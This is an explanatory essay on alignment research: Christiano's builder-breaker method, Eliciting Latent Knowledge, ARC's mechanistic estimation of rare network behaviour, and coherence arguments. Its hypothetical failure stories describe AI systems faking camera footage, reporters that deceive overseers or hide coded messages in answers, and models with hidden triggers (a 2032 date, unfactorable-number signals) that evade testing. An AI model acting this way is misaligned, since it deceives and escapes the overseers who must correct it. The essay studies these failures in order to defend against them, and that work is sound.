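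Christiano treats even an unlikely failure story as plausible until someone shows that it contradicts itself or something known about the world. If a story seems too strange to worry about, he tries to name the assumption that would rule it out, and may then adopt that assumption openly.

He expects this to be faster than experimental work, because telling one story about a simple, extreme case is easier than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice. He also thinks an algorithm that survives a very wide range of failure stories has a good chance of working even if nobody knows what future AI will look like. He put the chance of finding such an algorithm at 25 to 50 percent. If the search failed, he expected it to turn up "hard cases", simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems unavoidable.

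### Three proposals and the stories that broke them

Christiano's first example is training from human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras, and one model predicts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for plans that would get high ratings.

In the failure story, the predictive model has a more accurate picture of the world than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways the raters cannot see, for example by changing a configuration file to open a security hole and sending an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The AI could use this influence to make the cameras show false footage. Because a faked future can look better than any real one, the search picks a plan that fakes it. Christiano thought this was fairly likely to happen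 eventually but far from certain. For his purposes, it was enough that he knew of nothing that ruled it out.

Iterated amplification gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they would miss. To keep the assistants trustworthy, developers train them only on tasks that divide into pieces small enough for a person to check. But suppose the AI found its model of the world by using gradient descent to search a vast space of possible models of physics. The finished AI could not repeat that search or store all its intermediate results, so nobody could divide the work into pieces for assistants. The resulting model would also predict events off camera, such as what code a computer is running. Developers who refused to use it would lose to competitors, but if they did use it, they could not ask about the off-camera events, where the tampering would happen.

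Imitative generalization tries to close this gap. Developers search only among models that a person can understand with help, and choose one that seems plausible to the person and lets them predict the videos. The search therefore maximises

log P(model) + log P(videos | model)

where the first term measures how plausible the model seems beforehand and the second how well it predicts. In Christiano's failure story, the best model describes the world atom by atom, and the video can be read straight off the simulated atoms. A further statement about which atoms make up a person would lower the first term, because it is one more claim that could be false, and would leave the second unchanged. The search therefore omits the statement people need in order to understand what is happening.

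Christiano then found a flaw in his own story, which was that a computer cannot simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer itself. But the same problem arose when he replaced the atomic simulation with a model that was merely unfamiliar to people and simpler than their own, and he could not rule that version out.

### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) treats the remaining difficulty as a separate problem, known as ELK. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, people judge the forecasts, and the AI carries out the actions whose forecast looks best. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow take the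 theft into account. The problem is to train the AI to report the theft when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious first attempt is to add a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. Developers train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in harder cases.

To test this hope, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables with probabilities that link each variable to the ones it depends on. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's has one for where the diamond is. A *direct translator* searches the points for the diamond and converts its position into the human's terms. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the forecast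 video to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, where both reporters score perfectly, so training could produce either. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores better than the truthful reporter.

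Christiano and colleagues then tried to make training favor the direct translator. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100. That reporter would do as well as the direct translator on any trick a human operator could devise, but would miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

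Another proposal is to penalise complex reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty might favour the translator. But the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so it stays fixed as the AI improves, while the translator's complexity grows as the AI's model becomes larger or more foreign to human thinking, with no obvious upper limit. The penalty therefore starts to favour the simulator when the AI's concepts are furthest from ours, which is when people would most need the translator.

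A cleverer proposal uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor calculates that the diamond is gone before it calculates what the camera will show, so developers could penalise a reporter for using later results. The breaker responds with a thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently, and who steals the diamond only if the rigging succeeds. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. The dishonest reporter can therefore answer earlier than the honest one and gets the smaller penalty.

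Extra cameras would make deception harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI found ways to fool them. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes ways to defeat another proposal, in which an AI designs new sensors or experiments that would expose tampering. Christiano still put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at about 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

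### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions to ELK. *Consider trying the ELK contest*, a post by one entrant, explains that the contest existed mostly to find people to hire. The center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. To win a prize, a proposal only had to overcome the counterexamples listed so far. The center then described a new counterexample to each of the main winning strategies.

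The largest group of winners wanted to train a second AI on the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter if the answers helped the second AI with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's activations. Truthful answers should contain information that a human simulator's answers lack. But a reporter could hide a code in its answers by varying what it says about things people cannot check, such as events on the far side of the moon. Entrants proposed limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The center replied that enough uncheckable details might remain to carry a code, and acknowledged that this was a further pessimistic assumption.

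Other winners proposed training a series of gradually stronger predictors and penalising large changes from one reporter to the next. A translator might be the simplest reporter for a weak predictor, and small updates might then keep the reporter truthful. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest. The proposal could fail if a predictor switches to a fundamentally different way of predicting with no intermediate stage, because translating the new way could be more complex than adding a human simulator to handle it. A change of architecture could cause a similarly abrupt shift between one generation of AI and the next.

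Most submissions used approaches the center had already considered. Its researchers may have covered the simple ideas well, but everyone had also started from the same report, which could explain the overlap.

No proposal survived, so Christiano's alternative goal of finding a hard case became more important. A later post, the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, suggests one from number theory. If n is prime, aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n, for every whole number a. Almost all numbers that pass this test are prime, but 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 also passes for every a, because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are the prime factors of 561 minus 1. Numbers can pass for two different reasons, and an AI searching for a passing number with some extra property might find one that isn't prime.

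A diamond might likewise appear on camera for two reasons that no efficient procedure can tell apart. If so, training could not produce a truthful reporter, however strongly it rewarded honesty, and reading the network's internals would not help either. The analogy is incomplete, because better tests do separate primes from numbers like 561, and the center knew of no case without an efficient test. It still gave only about a 20 percent chance that different mechanisms can always be told apart in a way that would rule out tampering. The post is part of the center's wider plan to explain a network's behaviour from its computation, which it had already outlined in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

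### Algorithms and cryptography

Computer scientists often judge an algorithm by the input on which it performs worst. A guarantee for the worst case also covers inputs nobody foresaw, and Christiano wants something similar for AI. In practice, theorists also begin with a rough hard case, such as a network made of two dense clusters with only two links between them, and ask how the algorithm would fail on it. If someone doubts the argument, they can write out the whole network. Christiano concedes that this gives theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case than he has for AI, where the case involves a whole world that nobody can write out.

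Early cryptography is a closer comparison, because the builder-breaker method still relies on stories, as early cryptographers did. They told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn part of a secret, and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. One of these definitions, semantic security, requires that seeing an encrypted message give an eavesdropper no practical help in working out anything about its contents.

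Wei Dai, a programmer known for work on cryptography, asked Christiano why this comparison did not make him more pessimistic, since systems with security proofs have turned out to be vulnerable. Christiano replied that theorists could usually have described the attacks in advance, and that the people who built the systems had not made security a priority. If he is right, skilled breakers can usually anticipate the attacks that matter. But a security proof covers only the attacks included in its definitions, and a new kind of AI might fail in a way that no one had thought to include.

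### When is a failure story good enough?

Alignment researcher Rohin Shah liked the method but could not see how to tell when a story was good enough to reject an algorithm. One story seems to fit every proposal and is consistent with what is known about the world. In it, the designers overlook some circumstance, and the model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they considered but leads to disaster when the overlooked one occurs.

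Christiano answered that he would start from such a story and keep asking what the model had learned, why training would select it over the alternatives, and why it would lead to harm. Sometimes an answer contradicts the rest of the story, and he rejects it. Since nobody can specify billions of parameters, he stops after a limited number of attempts and accepts the story if it still seems possible. He agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah doubted that he could reproduce Christiano's judgements. The contest had the same difficulty on a larger scale, and the center said it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves.

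### Unrealistic models and contorted solutions

No real network is a tidy Bayes net or an atom-by-atom simulation, but Christiano argues that capable systems will probably reason in similar ways some of the time. He also says he knows of no safety method that works because a model is messy, so a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning. Messiness might only delay the failure. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a method that fails at a billion parameters in the tidy case might work until a trillion parameters in a real network.

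Artificial test cases aren't modelled on transformers, which is an advantage when preparing for unforeseen architectures. But they also make it hard to learn from experiments whether a hypothesized failure would happen.

A related criticism is that the method makes researchers treat one speculative danger after another as if it were certain. Each accepted story rules out more approaches, until only a few contorted ones are left. For example, a breaker can always say that an AI trained by rewards might learn to manipulate the rewards, and conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning is unsafe. The critic suspected, however, that a model pretrained on ordinary data would not begin with a detailed model of its own training. If it were rewarded for approaching a diamond, it might come to value diamonds before it thought about the reward process. Researchers would then do better to run experiments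 to find out which training conditions produce that result.

A defender of the method replied that a builder can make this argument, run the experiment as the next move, or claim only that failure is improbable. In the defender's view, people who treat every counterexample as decisive are using the method badly. The critic largely accepted this, and said the complaint was about how people usually use the method. The two still disagreed about how much experiments on today's networks can reveal about far more capable ones.

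The criticism is strongest if future systems resemble present ones, because researchers may be giving up simple methods that would have worked. If the architecture changes a lot, those experiments become less informative and the harder search looks more worthwhile. Christiano himself now expects fairly modest changes before AI is broadly superhuman.

### What the method still assumes

The formal statement of ELK starts with any architecture M_θ, a loss L(M_θ), and an optimiser that chooses the parameters θ to make the loss small. A solution must supply a modified architecture that can also answer questions, and a way to train it with similar resources. Such a solution would cover recurrent networks as well as transformers. But the formal statement assumes that the system comes from a search over parameters, and that its developers control the search and can connect a reporter to its internals.

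An AI that wrote its successor's parameters directly would not fit this description. A system that learned by updating a memory store would fit it only at first, because a reporter, like a probe, could go out of date. Christiano says the center tries not to rely on anything specific to gradient descent, and he has considered systems that search for ideas internally or invent new algorithms. He hopes a solution for ordinary training could also work for a search inside the model, but he has not shown that training would find the safe version of that search as easily as the unsafe one.

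ELK also assumes that the predictor has worked out the fact someone wants to ask about. *Is ELK enough?* describes "lazy" predictors for which even a complete solution to ELK might not reveal what is wrong with a plan. In one example, an AI builds a second AI that can tamper with the sensors. Asking whether the plan creates such an AI might expose that problem, but a subtler plan could require another question.

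Assumptions about an AI's surroundings would be easier to carry over to a new architecture because they don't depend on how the AI works inside, though they might be false. A reader of Christiano's post thought that researchers were too reluctant to make such assumptions, for example that a powerful body oversees the AI.

Finally, the method depends on what its users can imagine. A breaker's list contains only the worlds someone has described, whereas a theorist's worst case covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of.

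## Can a network's behaviour be predicted from its computation, whatever its design?

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on predicting a network's average behaviour from its computation, at least as accurately as anyone could by running the network on random inputs. ARC can measure its progress towards this goal. The goal keeps the ambition of the earlier worst-case work, because an average over all inputs includes the ones that no breaker thought of.

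ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple training scheme. Developers build a detector C that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. One process searches for a distribution of inputs, D, on which the model M fails often, while another adjusts M so that it fails less. Both require the probability of a catastrophe, which is the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from D. Random testing estimates this probability poorly when catastrophes are rare, because n trials without a catastrophe cannot rule out failure rates below about 3/n.

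Rare failures matter because a change in circumstances can make them common. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, testers would have to forge documents from 2032, and the model might notice an inconsistency. With a good estimator of the behaviour's probability, they could randomly fill in the details they cannot guess, such as the president's name. The estimator might identify three neurons that each respond to one correct detail and together switch on the bad behaviour. It would then give a worryingly high probability even though nobody had written a document that fooled the model.

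### Estimating without trusting examples

Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions hold, each true for one input in a million. If we can tell from the structure of the model and the input distribution that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of a catastrophe, (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes about 3 million runs, whereas random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe.

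ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows deductively from the structure of the computation. ARC has no formal definition of the word, but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

For example, suppose a network reads n bits, and the only available explanation suggests that its average output is 0. An estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for 20 bits, because it counts the 100 outputs it has checked and keeps the estimate of 0 for all the others. If the network returns 1 on every input, this answer is badly wrong. ARC believes that there would then be a short explanation for the network's behaviour, and that an estimator given this explanation would get the answer right.

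The rule makes sense because a deceptive model behaves well on exactly the examples its developers see. It also applies to a network's parts, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator cannot assume that they are correlated on other inputs.

An explanation in this sense is a formal object that an algorithm takes as input. It could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC's work therefore differs from most interpretability research, where the goal is a partial understanding that a person can use.

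### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. Let M be an architecture, θ its parameters, and M_θ(c, x) the network's output on an input with two parts, c and x. The principle says that for every architecture there is a mechanistic estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant number of times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

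Time(G) ≤ constant · Time(M_θ) / ε²

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

Here E_c and E_x are averages over random c and x, and Var_x is the variance as x changes. Averaging N random outputs gives a squared error of about the variance divided by N, so ε² corresponds to 1/N. The first condition gives the estimator about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network. The second requires it to be at least as accurate, on average, as averaging 1/ε² random outputs. With ε = 0.01, the estimator gets the time of roughly 10,000 runs and has to match the accuracy of 10,000 samples.

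ARC's first version had no variable c, so the explanation could just contain the network's average output for the estimator to copy. The final version adds c to prevent this. The explanation cannot depend on c, and the estimator has to do well on average over random values of c, so the explanation has to help with many questions at once.

ARC asks only that an estimator do at least as well as sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. If an output depends on 1,024 effectively random values and there is time to check only 512 of them, no method can do much better than sampling. ARC expects such an estimator to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

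The case for the principle rests on an older idea, the *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that every surprising regularity has a structural reason that can be stated about as briefly as the regularity itself. Suppose a rough calculation predicts that a circuit of logic gates will output 1 half the time, but it does so only 49 percent of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. Several gates may share an input. For "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)", multiplying the separate probabilities gives 1/16, but the true answer is 1/8 because x₂ appears twice. Or the output may depend only on the first ten input bits, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation could state either fact, and in the second case the estimator could then check the combinations.

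Mathematics offers some support. A short probabilistic argument convinces most mathematicians that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, even though a full proof may be long. But ARC's researchers could find no comparably simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture, which says that certain grids of +1s and −1s exist and which mathematicians overwhelmingly expected to be true. ARC has also stated a computational version of the no-coincidence principle. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of random networks as a good setting for studying it, because their outputs are nearly independent.

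### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC's best-developed estimator works on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple networks where every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. It uses *cumulant propagation*, which passes a description of the input distribution through the network instead of individual inputs.

Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and higher measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, or bell curve. In ARC's test problem, the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so every cumulant except the variances starts at zero.

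Each layer first multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W. This turns the means μ and covariances Σ into

μ′ = Wμ,  Σ′ = WΣWᵀ

and a similar exact rule covers the higher orders. The layer then applies an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The algorithm approximates this function with a polynomial, chosen to fit best where the neuron's input is likely to fall, and works out the cumulants of the result. It repeats both steps for every layer and returns the mean of the final output.

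If a first-layer neuron's squared weights add up to 2, its input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and its average output after ReLU is √(2/(2π)), or about 0.56. Calculating this average for every neuron and multiplying by the next layer's weights gives the exact average output of a network with one hidden layer. With a second hidden layer, the calculation is only approximate because the neurons feeding into that layer are correlated and no longer Gaussian, which the higher cumulants correct for.

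A layer of 256 neurons has 256³, or almost 17 million, third-order cumulants before allowing for symmetry, so the algorithm can't keep every cumulant and stops at some order K. Dropping the higher orders adds little error in a wide random network, because each neuron adds up many small, unrelated contributions and its input stays close to Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. Cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once don't shrink with width, and estimates were no better for wider networks unless the algorithm treated these cumulants separately.

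These rules depend on the architecture. Attention computes its weights from the activations, so a fixed matrix does not describe it. A recurrent network reuses its weights at every step, so it can build up structure that would be very unlikely in a random MLP. In late 2025 ARC listed random transformers, recurrent networks and image networks as open problems. In its mid-2026 overview, ARC says it still learns "new and important lessons" from each new architecture.

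Under the principle, every architecture has an estimator, but different architectures may need different ones. If the principle held for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, then a single estimator would work for every network, because any network can be rewritten as a program for that machine by adding only a fixed amount to its length. Nobody has built such an estimator. For now, the conjecture and the standard of success don't depend on the architecture, but the working algorithms do.

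### Results so far

Wu and colleagues proved that, for random MLPs of any fixed depth, their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width and ε² is the target squared error. Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of n. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and applies when ε² is no larger than about 1/n².

The team tested ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples to establish the right answers. At that width, and for the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. The method is also slower in practice than its operation count suggests. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that it often takes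 longer than sampling on a real computer, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

The test most relevant to safety concerned rare events. The team replaced the last activation function with a switch that outputs 1 only when its input exceeds 3, so that the average output is a small probability. With computation equivalent to 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. With the same computation, the mechanistic estimate had a typical error of under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about 1 in 570,000.

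Because the estimates are differentiable, the team could also train a network on them. They used gradient descent on the estimated loss to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the smaller network stopped being random as it learned.

ARC has also matched sampling on a simpler geometrical problem, which is to estimate what fraction of a sphere lies on the chosen side of all of many random flat boundaries through its centre. This is equivalent to estimating how often a random one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. The algorithm adds one boundary at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the region that remains. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to random logic puzzles and to permanents, which are quantities computed from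 grids of numbers.

Training makes the problem much harder. By late 2025 ARC had a partial method for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where gradient descent had trained only the second set of weights. The method explains a network using tables of numbers that describe the function the network computes, and ARC believes it could build up these tables during training. Calculating an estimate from them requires an infinite sum, which ARC could approximate by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

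*AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny trained networks that ARC released as test cases, shows that predicting behaviour from computation is still hard even for very small networks. One family of recurrent networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters, a few calculations predict the error rate of about one in 13,000, which would take tens of thousands of samples to measure. ARC more or less understands a 32-parameter network and can roughly match sampling on it. In a 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what five of the 16 neurons do, but most of the others have too many connections to analyse in the same way. ARC would regard matching sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

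In an earlier experiment on small but real language models, Hilton and Gabriel Wu tried to estimate how often transformers with one to four layers would rank a particular word highest, when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their white-box method split the final activations from each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, so that n runs gave n² combinations to use as samples. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. The white-box method used only the last layer, so this result is weak evidence against methods that use the whole computation. But Hilton acknowledged that ARC had not shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers.

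ARC has since opened part of the problem to outsiders. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators, but the challenge again covers only random MLPs.

### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since training normally starts from random parameters. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each step of training. In this version of the principle, for any training algorithm T there is an explaining algorithm E that runs alongside it, with

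Time(E) ≤ constant · Time(T)

If explaining a network took as long as training it, doing both would take twice as long as training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

Nobody yet knows what form such explanations should take. ARC's best guess is some type of compression. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, has very many parameters, but a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce them all. That program takes a long time to run, so a useful explanation might also include longer programs that run faster. ARC says in its overview that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

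Studying a network's finished parameters may not be enough to predict its behaviour. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's algorithm were scrambled this thoroughly in its parameters, no efficient analysis of them could reveal a planted trigger. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

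This also assumes that someone can observe how the system came to be, which is not obvious from the principle's abstract form. A developer who starts from an existing base model may have no record of its early training, and might have to train a new one from scratch. The explanation for a system with a growing memory would need updating for as long as the system was in use. If another AI had written the system, the explaining algorithm would have to track that AI's design work.

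Even a perfect estimate would depend on the detector, which a clever model might fool. ARC hopes to solve this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason, such as a camera feed that shows the diamond because someone has tampered with the camera. This is how ARC hopes to return to Eliciting Latent Knowledge. But no one has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and it is mostly on hold while ARC works on explaining why models perform well at all.

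### Objections from a former researcher

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left after concluding that its plans were very unlikely to work. His greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside a network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing in its parameters explains why the text has that pattern. An explanation of the model has to take such facts as given. But if the explanation could also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, the explanation would miss deception entirely.

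An algorithm that tries to explain more could instead run out of computing budget before it reaches the parts of the model that matter for safety. For example, a model might use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them. The algorithm could then use its whole budget working out the theory of gravity that connects them.

Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as a program playing chess against another program, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from the outside world. It would prefer the simplest facts that account for the model's performance. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. He also no longer thinks the search has to choose which topics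 deserve an explanation. A single explanation, about as large as the network, should capture all its learned structure, and the estimator can use its running time on the remaining unstructured detail.

ARC would learn facts about the data from samples, which seems to break its own rule. ARC argues that training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature to do so. This distinction is reasonable for ordinary text, but less so for text that other AI systems wrote. ARC has spent little time on real data, so these answers are still mostly plans.

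In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi questions whether the estimates would mean much in practice. Suppose a model turns dangerous only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of every 10,000 samples. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together in about eight of every trillion samples. But people who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones, so the real figure could be far higher. ARC answered that an estimate only has to reflect what the model has learned about such correlations, but after a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not say exactly what that meant.

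A scheming model could also wait for a signal that testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a 617-digit number that nobody could factor when the model was trained. The factors would almost never appear in inputs drawn from any distribution that people can sample, so even a correct estimate of the model's chance of misbehaving would be too small to train against. ARC accepts that its methods would have to handle distributions that no one can sample, such as inputs that contain the factors, but it has not worked out how.

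Matolcsi also pointed out that ARC had achieved little on rare events. At the time, it had only the experiment on small transformers and a theorem about a toy problem. The rare-event test by Wu and colleagues clearly improves on that record, but training had put no structure into the networks they tested, so those networks contained no hidden triggers of the kind that worry ARC.

### Christiano's odds

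Matolcsi gave the full programme a roughly zero chance of success, and reported that people at ARC usually said 10 to 20 percent. In 2026 Christiano said about 10 percent. He defined success as ARC finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending them to models trained on real data, and using them to answer questions that it cannot answer by sampling. ARC would have to do all this before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete.

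In giving this figure, he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it. Mathematicians have explained most of the patterns they found by hand, but nobody knows whether most of the far more complex patterns that gradient descent finds can also be explained.

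Christiano considers the programme the most promising single backup if existing alignment methods break down. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

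## Must every capable agent act as if it had consistent goals?

ARC still needs a new estimator for each new architecture. An older argument applies whatever the AI's design, because it assumes only that the AI is competent. According to this argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences will sometimes throw away things it values. A sufficiently capable agent would not do that, so it will act as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If this is right, researchers can start working out what incentives capable systems would have before anyone builds them.

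### The axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s what consistency requires. Their theory is about choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and L ≽ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M. They assumed four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
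- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence*: if L ≽ M, then a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise is at least as good as one that gives M with probability p and N otherwise, and the reverse also holds.

They proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that

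L ≽ M if and only if Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome xᵢ. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale.

The theorem covers anything that has preferences over lotteries, whatever its architecture. But it gives no reason to think that a capable agent will satisfy the axioms. Showing that it will requires a separate argument, usually a money pump.

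### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. It starts with A. It pays a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again and three cents less. The agent would have done better by its own standards if it had refused every trade, so trading was a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other available strategy does strictly better.

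Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives a version of this with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He also describes a money pump for agents that violate independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. For an agent that maximizes expected utility u, with u($0) = 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9u($5m). The second requires 0.45u($5m) > 0.5u($1m). Doubling both sides gives 0.9u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

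To exploit this, someone offers a game that starts with a coin flip. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays either a certain $1 million (A) or a 90 percent chance of $5 million (B), depending on how a switch is set. Before the flip, A amounts to a 50 percent chance of $1 million and B to a 45 percent chance of $5 million, so the player pays a cent to move the switch from A to B. If the coin lands tails, the player now prefers the certain million and pays another cent to move the switch back.

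Yudkowsky concludes that unless an agent visibly harms itself in such ways, its behaviour will look like expected-utility maximisation. He admits that perfect consistency takes too much computation, but suggests that people might be unable to spot a very powerful AI's remaining mistakes. He says his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He cites a real theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald, who showed that any decision rule either matches Bayesian reasoning from some starting beliefs or is dominated by a rule that does. However, Wald's proof assumes that every outcome has a numerical loss, so it cannot show that an agent must value outcomes on a single scale.

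### Agents that decline to compare

Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend. Let A− be A minus one dollar. An agent might prefer A to A− but have no preference between A and B, or between A− and B. This is different from finding A and B equally good, because then it would prefer B to A−.

A trader could offer this agent B in exchange for A, and then A− in exchange for B. The agent has no objection to either swap, but together they leave it a dollar worse off. Unlike the cyclic agent, which wanted all of its trades, this agent doesn't want either swap. It can therefore protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it refuses A− and keeps B. Following this rule never requires it to act against a preference.

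In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the claim that theorems show that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Dominated strategies do not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid them.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the fullest defence of the axioms, including pumps that work on agents who foresee the whole sequence of trades. His case for completeness assumes that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Thornley's rule violates this assumption because it makes the second choice depend on an option that is no longer available. That may be a good objection to the rule as an account of rationality, but it matters less for predicting AI, because a system that remembers its earlier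 choices can follow the rule even if doing so is irrational.

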